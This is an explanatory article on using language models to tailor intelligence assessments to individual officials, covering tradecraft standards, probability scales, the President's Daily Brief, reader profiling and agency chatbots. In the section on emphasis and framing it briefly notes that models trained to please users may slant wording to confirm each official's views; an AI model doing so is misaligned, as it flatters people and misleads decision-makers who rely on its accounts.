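# AI-generated intelligence assessments tailored to individual officials: design, over-reliance and human accountability

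## How intelligence assessments are written and delivered to officials

An intelligence assessment is a document in which a government's analysts judge what is happening in the world, or what will probably happen next, to help an official make a decision. The official may be a president, minister, senior civil servant or military commander. Defence Intelligence, the analytical arm of the British Ministry of Defence, divides the work into insight, which explains past events, and foresight, which predicts future ones.

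Intelligence agencies have long tailored assessments by hand for their most senior readers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could extend this to everyone on the distribution list, by giving each official a separate version or letting officials put questions directly to an agency's reports. Very little evidence about such systems has come from the agencies themselves. The existing practice is much better documented, because governments have published their rules for it and former CIA officers have described it.

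### From raw reporting to finished intelligence

Raw reporting is material from a single source, such as an agent's account of a meeting, an intercepted call or a satellite photograph of a port. The agent may be lying and the photograph may be a week old. Analysts produce finished intelligence by comparing such reports with one another and with public information, reaching a judgement and having colleagues check it. An official who reads only the raw reports has to do the comparing alone. In *Adapting Australian intelligence to the information age*, Scott (2023) describes the analyst's job as turning raw intelligence into useful information, and argues that Australia should define intelligence by that usefulness, whether or not it is secret.

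*Intelligence and Policymaking* (Gomez, 2023) summarises the official American account of how assessments are produced, a cycle of six steps. Policymakers decide which issues need attention. Agencies collect raw intelligence by technical or human means, and specialists convert it into a form that analysts can use. Analysts then work out what it means, and the agencies deliver the product and evaluate it for relevance, bias, accuracy and timeliness. Gomez, who spent more than 20 years in and around the US agencies, adds that practitioners treat the cycle as notional. Officials rarely send in requests, so managers and analysts often choose the subjects themselves, and several layers of managerial review can leave a text out of date. In the UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, the skill of informing decision-making begins with the decision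 that the customer (the trade's word for the official) needs to make.

Beth Sanner oversaw the US president's daily intelligence document and later briefed Donald Trump in his first term. In The Cipher Brief's interview *Donald Trump and the President's Daily Brief*, she says that, among other checks, she wanted the document's staff to ask the government's senior regional and subject specialists whether a dissent was valid, whether the editing had kept the meaning, and whether the conclusion matched the previous line on the subject. On large questions, several agencies write together through the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 American agencies. *‘Little lily pads’*, a 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two officials as saying that the CIA has stopped co-authoring assessments with the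 Council. A CIA spokesperson replied that the agency "participates fully" in the process.

### The nine tradecraft standards

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded in 2003, and the search for the weapons found nothing. The National Intelligence University, which teaches and does research for the agencies, counts the Iraq paper among several estimates of the period that stated levels of confidence without defining them or giving criteria. Readers could not tell what the agencies' confidence was based on.

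The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a reform law in 2004 that made the agencies answerable for sound analysis, and the Director's office turned the demand into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007. The 2015 revision, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence), requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and drawn from all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, which in plain words tell analysts to do the following:

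1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are, including a source's access, motives and possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception.
2. State how uncertain each major judgement is and why, and name the signs that would make it more or less so.
3. Keep reported information apart from assumptions and from the analysts' own judgements, and explain what happens to a judgement if an assumption fails.
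4. Weigh plausible alternatives, above all where uncertainty is great or an improbable event would have large effects.
5. Deal with what matters to the reader and spell out the implications.
6. Put the main message first, argue clearly and acknowledge contrary information.
7. Explain whether the judgement has changed since the last publication, and tell readers where agencies differ.
8. Judge as accurately as the evidence allows, without dodging hard calls for fear of being wrong.
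9. Use maps, charts and other visuals where they convey the point better than prose.

ODNI's analytic standards require some tailoring but also limit it. Under standard five, assessments should be relevant to the reader, and agencies are to apply all the standards in a way that suits the product's customers. But under the rule on political independence, assessments must not be "distorted by, nor shaped for, advocacy of a particular audience ...". Standard eight, on accuracy, also requires that the reader receive the message the analyst meant to send, so someone who rewords an assessment for one official can break that standard without changing any facts.

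Britain's counterpart is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post that dates from 2005 and is housed in the Joint Intelligence Organisation. According to the organisation, PHIA leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. The common standards PHIA maintains cover many of the same points, including the duty to explain a change from earlier published judgements.

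### Probability, confidence and the word "likely"

Standard two calls for both probability, which is how likely the judged event is, and confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are. Readers easily confuse the two. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads is only a half, but confidence in that figure is very high.

Likelihood and confidence are still connected. The National Intelligence University illustrates this with two invented countries. Analysts could sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, since nobody can be nearly sure of something on evidence they distrust. Senior American readers complained that they could not tell what the two measures meant when both appeared together, and in 2013 a deputy director told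 analysts on the president's daily document to put them in separate statements. The 2015 directive made this a general rule, barring analysts from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

Agencies continued to use different criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and most products seemed to default to "moderate". The University's paper, which covers events to April 2019, even raised the question of whether the agencies should replace confidence levels or stop trying to fix them. The British method is more explicit about what goes into the rating. Under the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts score the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is, then state where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

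For probability, both countries tie set phrases to numerical ranges.

| US term (Directive 203) | US range | UK term (Probability Yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
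| Likely / probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The American and British scales differ only slightly on "likely", which covers probabilities up to 80% on the American scale and about 75% on the British one. An American analyst would call a 78% chance "likely", but that figure has no British term because the yardstick leaves gaps of about five points between neighbouring bands. The scales differ more at lower probabilities. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in American usage and a "realistic possibility" in British usage, and those phrases would give two ministers different impressions. The British scale also has no term for an even chance.

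The UK government prefers to express probability in words because most judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a bare "55%" would look too precise. This is reasonable, but readers need the table of probability ranges to know what each word means. Anyone who rewrites an American assessment for a British reader, by hand or by machine, has to keep the original range and choose the British word for it.

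### What a language model does when it drafts

A language model learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large body of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, adds one of the more probable fragments to the text, and repeats. A page takes several hundred such steps. Developers train the model further with example answers and ratings of its output, so that it usually answers questions helpfully. In a step called retrieval, a chatbot that works from an agency's reports first finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

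The probabilities in this process apply to fragments of words, not to events in the world. When a model writes that an invasion is "likely", the word appears because it fits the passage, and nothing guarantees that anyone has judged the odds to be between 55 and 80%. Sourcing has the same weakness. The same steps produce sentences copied from a report, sentences that combine two reports and sentences with no basis in any report, and all three may read equally well. An analyst can instruct the model to label which is which, and the labels may well be right, but they are also predicted text, so somebody has to check them against the documents.

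*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government analyst during a fellowship at Harvard, applies standards three and four to AI tools. If a surveillance team reports that an espionage suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over, a tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" replaces the team's observations with a judgement. To meet standard three, the tool would have to quote the observations, cite the report, and only then suggest that the suspect was trying to lose followers, with a source for what such driving looks like. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the finding would have to change. Standard four would also require the tool to give a plausible alternative and explain why it is weaker.

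McMahon derives these requirements from the wording of the directive and proposes an experiment to test tools against them. The requirements are a specification and don't measure how well any product performs. They also apply to tools used by trained analysts, who see a draft before any official does.

### The President's Daily Brief and the person who carries it

Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower received daily compilations of intelligence, but nobody wrote or edited these to suit them. Tailoring began in June 1961, according to former CIA officer David Priess in Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*. John F. Kennedy's military aide found the existing publications too full of jargon and classification markings, and asked two CIA officers for one concise, conversational document each morning, small enough to fold into a suit pocket. They produced a prototype of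 the President's Intelligence Checklist overnight. Kennedy kept the Checklist from his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, who on taking office did not warm to something so plainly made for his predecessor. In December 1964 the CIA reformatted and renamed it for Johnson, and the President's Daily Brief has gone to the White House every working day since.

Every president has changed the format, the readership or both. Richard Nixon at one point restricted formal distribution to himself and Henry Kissinger. Jimmy Carter allowed only four other readers so that the Brief could include more of the most sensitive material. Bill Clinton's list grew to more than two dozen readers, and George W. Bush cut it to six before adding people back. By the end of Barack Obama's second term, more than 50 people received the contents. Obama read the Brief on a tablet.

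The Obama-era Brief also came in three versions a day. The president and ten others got the fullest one, with highly sensitive operational information. A somewhat larger group got one without covert action programmes, and everyone else got a top secret version with nothing operationally sensitive. According to Engelsberg Ideas, the versions differed by which secrets their readers could see, and nothing in its account suggests that they reached different conclusions. During a visit, George W. Bush showed Vladimir Putin a Brief that staff had prepared specially so that Putin could see it.

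Most of this tailoring served the president. "It's his book", Sanner says, and the couple of dozen other senior officials who got the Brief in her time read a document prepared for him. That did not suit George Shultz, who as head of the Bureau of the Budget in 1970 asked to come off the list because he found nothing useful in the Brief.

The way presidents receive the Brief has varied as much as its text. Clinton took almost no briefings in person but read the document. Trump did not read it in his first term, according to Sanner in The Cipher Brief, and she or her predecessor briefed him aloud two or three times a week for half an hour to an hour. She came to prefer this schedule because the time between briefings let her combine stories from several agencies into one account, whereas the written Brief might hold six unrelated items. International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer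 Briefings Than Biden and Obama*, citing NBC, reports that in 2025 staff under Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, discussed making the Brief a video in the style of a Fox News segment. NBC had counted 14 sessions since Trump's return to office, against 55 over a similar period of his first term, 90 for Joe Biden and 63 for Obama. CIA director John Ratcliffe told a Senate hearing in March 2026 that he briefs the president "probably on average 10 to 15 times a week", according to The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard Reveals How Little Intel Trump Is Getting on Iran*. The figures may not conflict, since NBC counted formal sessions on the Brief and Ratcliffe seems to have meant any briefing he gives.

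George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director, set a routine for his senior officials that shows clearly what a briefer adds to the document. A CIA officer brought the book to each official in person and either briefed it aloud or stood by while the official read. The officer answered questions, wrote down those that needed an expert, and took the book back to headquarters the same day. The officer also passed the questions on to the analysts, who learned from them what their readers wanted to know. Scott writes that, to deliver intelligence, Australian agencies must likewise know what their customers already know and think, including unverified information they get from elsewhere.

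Briefers also bring bad news. Sanner called herself "the skunk at the garden party", the one person in the room whose job was to tell the president what others preferred not to, and she says that Trump never held it against her. This is her own account, and it would help to hear from the officials she briefed. She acknowledges that a superior could easily interfere by telling the briefer to leave out an item or by calling the analysis poor afterwards. Outsiders can check little of this because most of the documents remain secret. In September 2026 the CIA declassified 71 items from the Brief, all connected with the 11 September attacks, and called it the agency's largest release on that subject.

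### How close analysts should stand to policymakers

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who served in wartime intelligence and became the leading theorist of American analysis, argued in 1949 that the central intelligence body should sit outside every department that makes policy, because inside one it would become an "unabashed apologist for a given policy". He and another early writer, George Pettee, cited the Second World War, when they thought military analysis had gone wrong because analysts worked too close to commanders. This reasoning implies that policymakers must not steer conclusions and analysts must not recommend policy. Many officials of the time agreed because they thought anyone who starts considering policy options will pick the facts that favour the preferred one.

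Kent held that intelligence needs to be close enough to policy planning to get guidance, but not so close that it loses its integrity of judgement. He thought too much distance was a far greater danger than too little, though he is known for a more absolute view.

Gomez, who gathers the critics' arguments, contends that separating analysts from policymakers has produced an honest profession whose work policymakers increasingly do without. The critics say analysts write with little idea of what the reader needs. Policymakers talk directly to foreign leaders and read widely, so they act as their own analysts, and the professionals cannot add context when it would help. The critics also doubt that distance makes analysts objective. Analysts far from power still have biases and still want to please, and they can do little to stop someone from misrepresenting an assessment once it leaves the building.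 Gomez would place analysts inside policy offices at every level, with colleagues at headquarters supplying conventional analysis, and trusts the ethic built up over 75 years to keep them honest.

That trust is the weak point. Gomez, writing in 2023, relies on case studies that found only that closeness does not necessarily distort analysis, and on literature in which open attempts at politicisation (bending intelligence to suit a policy) are rare. In 2025 Mike Collins lost his post as head of the National Intelligence Council, apparently because its assessment on a matter concerning Venezuela did not fit the administration's policy. Pressure from above now looks less rare than the critics supposed, but Collins's council was already outside the policy departments, as Kent had wanted, and that distance did not protect him.

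## Choosing what to tailor to each official

### The Australian case for tailoring

Chris Taylor, a senior fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, made the case for tailoring in his June 2026 report *Reading the Room: Redesigning intelligence product for the AI age*. He summarises it in *Australia's intelligence community can't meet the AI age with an analogue product* (2026), published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. He argues that Australia's agencies have spent 25 years getting better at collecting and analysing intelligence, but still design many of their products as if the job ends with a written report. Ministers have little time, he says, and intelligence that arrives late or in an awkward form will lose influence however good it is.

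When the project began, Taylor wrote in The Strategist's *AI is revolutionising journalism. Intelligence is next* that the most senior readers in Canberra receive a "blizzard" of single-source reports and finished assessments, typically on paper, plus some digests. Information flows one way and agencies personalise little of it, which he attributes to security concerns and a lack of resources. Outside classified settings, the same people are getting used to chatbots that give a single answer they can refine by asking again, and to browsers that summarise what an author wrote. If such tools reach classified networks, officials may end up with tailored assessments even if agencies have not decided to provide them.

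A small American survey gives him some support. In March 2023 Katherine Kurata and a colleague at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, sent a questionnaire to 299 current and former national security officials, and 86 answered. Over three-quarters said they would be likely to use insights from AI tools with access to classified intelligence. Written products and briefings made up nearly 60% of what respondents had received but only 47.7% of what they wished they had received. Visualisations made up 3.5% of what they had received and 11.6% of what they wished for, which in a sample of 86 would be 3 people and 10. SCSP staff already knew everyone they invited, and the survey ran on Google Forms, which many people in secure buildings cannot open. The answers about physical access matter more for design, since 54.1% had to go to another room, floor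 or building to read intelligence. Secure screens at their desks might help those people more than rewording the reports.

Agencies also have competitors. SCSP notes that private companies can now sell American officials tailored analysis of breaking events, sometimes ahead of the agencies. Officials can also bypass slow official systems. Taylor had already studied innovation in the Australian agencies in *Match-fit for the global contest?* (2025). In *Nurture, sustain innovation to make Australian intelligence ‘match fit’*, published in The Strategist, he named readers' changing habits as one of the pressures on those agencies. He gave "Signal-gate" as a cautionary example, in which senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss a military strike.

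*Reading the Room* sketches three scenarios:

- **Direct questioning.** Officials put questions to an agency's holdings through a secure AI interface, which may produce judgements that no analyst has seen.
- **Hyper-personalisation.** Agencies fit each product to what a reader has asked for and to what the reader's behaviour implies, in content as well as format.
- **Automated sanitisation.** Software removes the details that would expose a source or method, and sends the result to operators, departments and foreign partners.

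Taylor notes that people already do all of this, but slowly and at much greater cost. He also lists drawbacks for each scenario, including false confidence, unclear accountability and systems that readers can steer towards the answers they want. The speakers in ASPI's *Special episode*, a podcast about the report, add the loss of nuance and compare the accountability problem to that of a self-driving car, which nobody can hold liable for its mistakes.

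His recommendations are general. Agencies should treat the way officials consume intelligence as a strategic question, learn from allies and other knowledge industries, train staff to explain and challenge AI as well as use it, and redesign their products to make human judgement more visible. Australia should do its own thinking about this rather than leave it to the United States. Most of this is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't specify which parts of an assessment may differ from one reader to the next. "Content" could cover a shorter list of topics for a busy minister, or a rosier outlook for a minister who dislikes bad news.

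Two companies with an interest in the subject supported the report. They are Fivecast, which sells software for gathering intelligence from public sources, and the consultancy KPMG. Fivecast's co-founder appeared on the podcast with Taylor. ASPI is a company owned by the Australian government, and its *Corporate Plan 2025–26* (2026) lists new funding and revenue streams among its objectives. None of this makes Taylor wrong, and Fivecast publicises one finding that is awkward for anyone selling AI. According to its *AI in intelligence analysis*, research cited in the report describes a "synthetic authorship penalty", in which trust falls once people know that AI was involved. Trust falls most in high-trust sectors such as banks and airlines, and the report counts intelligence among them. Officials may therefore trust a tailored version less if the agency discloses that AI helped produce it.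 In the SCSP survey, 55.8% of respondents expected AI insights to be as good as human ones or better, but ChatGPT was only a few months old at the time and they had no classified equivalent to judge.

### Two more ambitious proposals from the CIA's journal

In *Emergent Intelligence*, published in the CIA's professional journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) propose replacing the cycle of collection, analysis and delivery with a network in which all of these happen at once. Rachel Grunspan is a retired CIA officer, and her co-authors work on digital strategy at the agency. They promise policymakers real-time insights "tailored to the complexities of the global landscape", which means tailored to events rather than to the reader. Delivery would be tailored to people, with AI systems managing the flow of information, deciding who most needs each insight and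 sending it to them.

Grunspan and colleagues expect the change to come in phases. At first, AI will automate routine processing and officers will verify the results. Later, it will work as a collaborator that merges sources and will "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which is hard to reconcile with the American rule that analysts must distinguish reported information from assumptions. Finally, it will monitor world events, develop strategies and find opportunities to influence adversaries, while people oversee it and make the final decision. They acknowledge that all this depends on substantial advances in AI, and they present no trial of it.

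Russo (2026), in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, objects that intelligence meant to shape outcomes is no longer analysis. He cites the American rules under which agencies inform decisions but do not recommend policy, though he would welcome AI that strengthened sourcing or tested assumptions. His objection matters for tailoring because once a product contains a plan for influencing another state, tailoring it to an official means fitting advice to that official's preferences. The rule against shaping analysis for a particular audience then becomes very hard to follow.

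In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, begins with what customers want, as Taylor does. He argues that generative AI increases the pressure on agencies to change how they work, describes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, and proposes investments and policy changes to achieve them. He warns that without change, the American agencies could become obsolete before they notice. *After the intelligence cycle*, an essay in The Cipher Brief, cites him to support a related point, that the old cycle assumed one kind of reader, a narrowly defined institutional decision-maker, and that this assumption no longer holds.

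### Format, length and medium

An agency that allows some tailoring has to decide what may differ between officials' versions. The risk is lowest for layout and highest for conclusions. Whatever the agency tailors, it can keep a shared core of judgements, probabilities, confidence levels and dissents identical for every reader.

Agencies have adapted the format of intelligence briefings to individual presidents for decades, from Kennedy's pocket-sized checklist to Obama's tablet. AI makes it affordable to do this for hundreds of readers. An official could get a page of text, a chart or an audio version for the car, with the same conclusion in each.

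The usual mistake is to cut too much. Suppose a 300-word assessment has an 80-word shared core. An editor can reduce it to 150 words without touching the core, but a 50-word version has to cut some of the core, and the easiest things to drop are the confidence level and the agency that disagreed. Changing the medium causes similar problems. Someone listening in a car cannot look up the range that "likely" stands for, so the recording has to give the numbers. A video version would need the same care.

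Software can find these faults easily by comparing every version with the shared core and rejecting any that omits part of it. This means no version can be shorter than the core. An official who wants to read less can receive fewer items, but that carries different risks.

### Which items an official receives

Choosing which items each official receives saves the most time. If an agency publishes 40 items a day and each takes four minutes to read, all 40 take two hours and 40 minutes, while eight take 32 minutes. In the SCSP survey, about 74% of respondents spent half an hour or more a day on intelligence and nearly 28% spent an hour or more, so most would have time for about eight items and very few would have time for all 40.

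A 2024 independent review of Australia's intelligence agencies considered using AI to curate intelligence for consumers. A writer in The Strategist found it curious that the review included little else about technology at the point where intelligence meets policy, and judged that the agencies were using AI mostly for collection, sorting and translation.

An official cannot notice that an important item was left out, because every item they do read may be accurate and well written. The omission tends to come to light when an event surprises a minister although the agency had reported the warning signs to somebody else. An agency can look for omissions earlier by logging what each official did not receive and checking the log against later events. It can also count the items that reached nobody. Both checks require the system to record what it left out as well as what it delivered.

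### Depth of explanation

A new minister may need a paragraph on what a centrifuge does to understand an assessment of a nuclear programme, while a weapons specialist would rather have the data. Agencies have long tried to write for what the reader knows, but one document for 50 people has to be written at one level. This limitation matters most in technical fields. Among the SCSP respondents, 29% said intelligence support most needed to improve in science and technology, and 26% said economics.

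When a language model adds explanations to an assessment, it can write background from its training data that no analyst has sourced. A simplified explanation may also leave out an assumption that the argument depends on. For example, if an estimate of a country's bomb programme assumes that there is no second, hidden plant, the short explanation has to include that assumption. Reviewers can look for background sentences without citations. If several officials who read the short version ask a question that the long version answers, the editor cut too much.

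The other mistake is to misjudge how much an official knows. Senior officials do not always like to admit that they need the basics. An agency can avoid guessing by sending everyone the same text with expandable sections, so that readers choose how much to see.

### Emphasis and framing

The order of an assessment and the consequences it leads with affect what people take from it. Some tailoring of both is useful, because a health official and a defence official should not have to search through the same five implications to find the ones relevant to them.

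Tailoring becomes a problem when the emphasis follows the reader's opinions. "There is a 30% chance that the ceasefire collapses" and "there is a 70% chance that the ceasefire holds" express the same probability but leave different impressions. If the minister who negotiated the ceasefire always gets the second wording and a sceptical colleague always gets the first, both will have their existing views confirmed, even though neither wording is false. Models that learn to please their users may start tailoring this way without anyone asking them to.

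Reviewers would have to compare versions over weeks to detect the drift, checking whether bad news appears lower on the page for some officials, or whether dissents move to the end when they contradict a reader's known position.

Tailoring the emphasis for an official can also turn into giving advice. Taylor asks whether AI could take an official straight from a piece of intelligence to "what should I do". Many officials would welcome this, since the SCSP respondents saw room for improvement in analysis tied directly to policy options. An agency can set out the consequences of each option, but a system that uses information about a minister to rank the options for them has moved from analysis into the advocacy that Russo warns about.

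### One judgement written for three officials

An invented case shows how far an agency can go without touching the judgement. Norvia, a coastal state, may close the Kessel Strait. Every reader gets this text:

> Norvia will likely (55–75%) close the Kessel Strait to foreign merchant ships for at least a week before the end of March. Confidence is moderate because two sources with good access agree, but neither has reported since 10 January. Naval analysts disagree and judge a closure unlikely (25–35%) because Norvia imports its own fuel through the strait.

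The probability terms follow the British yardstick, and the confidence level has its own sentence, as the American directive requires. The text after the core differs for each official.

| Reader | Format | Text after the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | One paragraph on a tablet | If the strait closes, fuel prices will probably rise within days, and neighbouring governments will ask for a joint protest. |
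| Trade official | A page with a table of goods | If the strait closes, ships carrying a fifth of the country's fertiliser imports will need a detour of about nine days. |
| Commander | A map with a short caption | Norvia has four patrol boats at the nearest port, enough to stop merchant ships but not naval escorts. |

Tailoring for three readers has added three pieces of analysis, each of which needs checking. Somebody has to source the fertiliser figure, and a naval analyst has to vouch for the claim about escorts. Approval is already the slow part. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes machine output that arrives in seconds and then waits hours or days for coordination and approval.

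The commander's sentence has a subtler problem. Four patrol boats near the strait matter for planning, but they are also evidence about whether Norvia means to close it, so the minister and the trade official would want to know about them too. A sensible rule is to give everyone any information that bears on whether the event will happen, and to vary only the consequences for each reader's job. Here, the information about the boats would move into the shared core, and the remark about escorts would stay in the commander's version.

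Careless tailoring could mislead each official in a different way. "Norvia is preparing to close the strait" would give the commander a certainty that nobody has claimed. "There is a risk of disruption" would give the trade official a phrase that could mean 5% or 90%. Leaving the naval analysts' view out of the minister's version would remove the best reason for doubt. Software that checks the core word for word would catch all of these errors, but it would miss a closing sentence, added for the minister alone, saying that Norvia has bluffed before. Even if true, that sentence would lower the minister's estimate of the danger and leave the other officials' estimates unchanged. Only a person reading the additions side by side is likely to notice the difference.

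### Changing the judgement itself

The remaining option is to give different officials different probabilities. People who propose this usually argue, reasonably, that officials have different stakes. A commander wants early warning and can tolerate false alarms, while a trade official who sends importers on an unnecessary and costly detour will not be listened to again. So it may seem helpful to tell the commander "highly likely" and the trade official "realistic possibility".

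An official's stakes should affect the decision, not the estimate. In a simple model, a precaution costs C and, if the event happens, prevents a loss of L. It is worth taking when the event's probability is higher than C divided by L. If moving an escort ship costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10, the commander should move it whenever the chance of closure is above 10%. If a detour costs 8 units and would prevent a loss of 10, the trade official should order it only when the chance is above 80%. With the shared estimate of 55–75%, the commander acts and the trade official waits. Even the naval analysts' lower figure would not change either decision. Both officials can therefore make the right decision from the same estimate. If the agency also adjusted the estimate to reflect each official's stakes, it would count those stakes twice.

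Under the 2004 reform act, McMahon notes, the US Director of National Intelligence must make someone responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of political considerations. An agency that adjusted a probability to suit its reader would also be failing this legal duty.

Tailoring is harder when an official is not cleared to see all the evidence. If the trade official has no clearance for the two human sources, the agency could recalculate the judgement from the remaining evidence, perhaps a few satellite images, and arrive at "realistic possibility". It would then have two official probabilities for one event. It seems better to keep the full estimate and state that part of the evidence is withheld, although the reader then has to take more on trust. Automated sanitisation would make versions with withheld evidence far more common and could introduce errors. Software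 that deletes everything about the two sources might also delete the fact that neither has reported since 10 January, which would make the evidence look more recent than it is.

### How a system builds a profile of an official

A system needs a description of the reader before it can tailor an assessment. Taylor calls the raw material for this description the "expressed and implicit wishes" of consumers. The official or a private secretary states the expressed wishes on a form, giving the portfolio, the preferred length, the countries of interest and the decisions due this month. The system infers the implicit wishes from behaviour, such as which items the official opens, how long they stay open and what questions follow. The CIA officers who carried the Brief to George H. W. Bush's officials collected much the same information when they took questions back to headquarters. Because they were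 in the room, they could also tell whether an official had stopped reading out of boredom or to answer the telephone.

A log of which reports an official reads doesn't show why. An official who closes a report after ten seconds may have found it useless or may have understood it at once. If the system misreads this behaviour, the error can become permanent. Suppose a system gives each subject a weight of 1, multiplies the weight by 0.9 every time the official skips a report on it, and stops sending the subject when the weight drops below 0.6. Five skipped reports, perhaps all from one week of travel, bring the weight to 0.59. The official then has no chance to open a report on the subject, so the weight never recovers. A designer can prevent this by letting weights rise again over time, or by having the system suggest changes that take effect only if the official accepts them.

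The profile also needs owners. One workable arrangement would be this:

| Entry in the profile | Where it comes from | What it may affect | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, clearances, decisions due | Government records, the official's office | Selection and implications | Agency staff |
| Length, medium, reading times | The official | Format | The official |
| Knowledge of a subject | The official and the briefer | Depth | Either of them |
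| Items opened, follow-up questions | System logs | Suggestions only | Nobody; the official can read it |
| Policy views, reactions to past judgements | None: the agency does not store them | Nothing | Nobody |

The rule in the last row will be the hardest to follow. A thumbs-up button is the obvious way to improve a product, but it records which assessments an official likes, and the agency should not know that. A minister who marks down gloomy assessments teaches the system to send cheerful ones. The official's power to edit also needs limits. Ministers can reasonably ask for less on a subject, but the agency must keep the right to send them unwelcome warnings.

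Access to profiles also matters for security. A finished profile shows what a minister worries about and does not understand, so it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service and possibly to a rival in the same cabinet. Analysts need some of this information to write relevant assessments, but they probably don't need logs of what an official has read. A superior who could see that a deputy had read every item on a sensitive subject could use that to pressure the deputy.

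### Whether a cabinet can still share one picture

The most serious objection to tailoring is that it might undermine the shared understanding of cabinets and security councils, which make decisions together. Taylor himself raises this possibility about hyper-personalisation.

Officials may have little reading in common if a system chooses items for each of them independently. If two officials each receive 8 of the day's 40 items, any given item has a one-in-five chance of reaching each of them and a one-in-25 chance of reaching both. They therefore share 1.6 items on average, and on about one day in seven they share none. In a council of five, all five receive the same item about once in 78 days, and about 13 of the 40 items each day reach none of them.

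Real choices would not be independent. News of an invasion would go to everyone, which raises the overlap. Selecting by portfolio lowers it, because a trade minister and a defence minister may have hardly any subjects in common and could share fewer items than they would by chance. The figure of 1.6 is a reference point, and an agency would have to measure its own overlap.

Before deciding how much tailoring would weaken the picture officials share, an agency should also measure how much they share now, for example by counting the items two officials both open in an ordinary month. They may share less than the objection to tailoring implies. No minister reads all the material that circulates in Canberra. Respondents to the SCSP survey relied more on news media (29%) than on the intelligence agencies (23.2%) for daily information. Even the president's Brief, the nearest thing to a common text,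 did not suit all its other readers.

The most direct reply to the objection is to give all officials some of the same items, as well as the same core judgements. If editors choose three items that everyone receives and the system picks the other five from the remaining 37, two officials share about 3.7 items on average, and every member of the council has read the same three. The shared items take up three of each reader's eight places. The editors who choose them gain influence, but it is at least a familiar kind that can be traced to a named person. Australia's 2024 review recommended something similar for spoken briefings. According to the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, it proposed that the Office of National Intelligence and the domestic security service brief the full cabinet in person on changes in the country's security environment.

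Agencies could also give each official a list of the titles of items the system left out. Thirty-two titles of a dozen words each would take about two minutes to read. An official could then ask for an item the system had wrongly dropped, but only if someone read the list, and in practice that would often be a private secretary. Some titles are too secret to show every official, so those with the lowest clearances would get the least complete lists.

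The system would mark every sentence written for one reader and let colleagues open one another's versions. This would make differences in framing visible, which a list of titles cannot do. Two ministers could then see that they disagree because one read about fuel prices and the other about patrol boats. Some ministers will refuse to share their versions, since a version shows part of its reader's profile.

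A simpler rule may help more than any of these. Officials could read tailored versions day to day and switch to one identical paper for any matter a group is about to decide. The paper would be too long for some of them and too basic for others, as cabinet papers generally are.

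## Building a chatbot that answers from intelligence reports

The tailoring described above starts from an assessment that analysts have already written. In the direct questioning that Taylor describes, a chatbot instead writes a new answer from whatever reports it finds. American agencies have built several chatbots, so far mainly for their own staff.

### The chatbots agencies have disclosed

The best known of these chatbots is Osiris, which the CIA built for all 18 American intelligence agencies. It works much like ChatGPT but draws on open sources, meaning public or commercially available material. According to SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an Associated Press interview with Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thousands of analysts use it. Mulchandani said the CIA mainly uses language models for summarising, because no open-source analyst can read everything the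 agency collects in a day. Analysts then look into the details themselves, and must be able to explain the data they cite and how they reached their conclusions. He compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend", good for unexpected ideas but bad at anything that needs precision.

ChatDIA belongs to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supports the American armed forces. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* describes it as the first chatbot of its type on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a top-secret network. DIA started it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December. Major General Robert Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, wants to connect the agency's applications and build agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The trade site ExecutiveGov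 reported that by August 2026 DIA was adapting ChatDIA to an open standard that links AI applications to other systems. None of these accounts gives an error rate or explains how ChatDIA cites its sources.

The CIA also has a tool that lets analysts talk to simulated foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that the agency developed it over two years to help analysts profile leaders, which involves combining secret and public information. It differs from the other two tools because everything it produces is a guess about how someone would behave. An analyst who knows the leader's file can use such a guess to test an idea, but a minister might remember the conversation as evidence of what the leader thinks.

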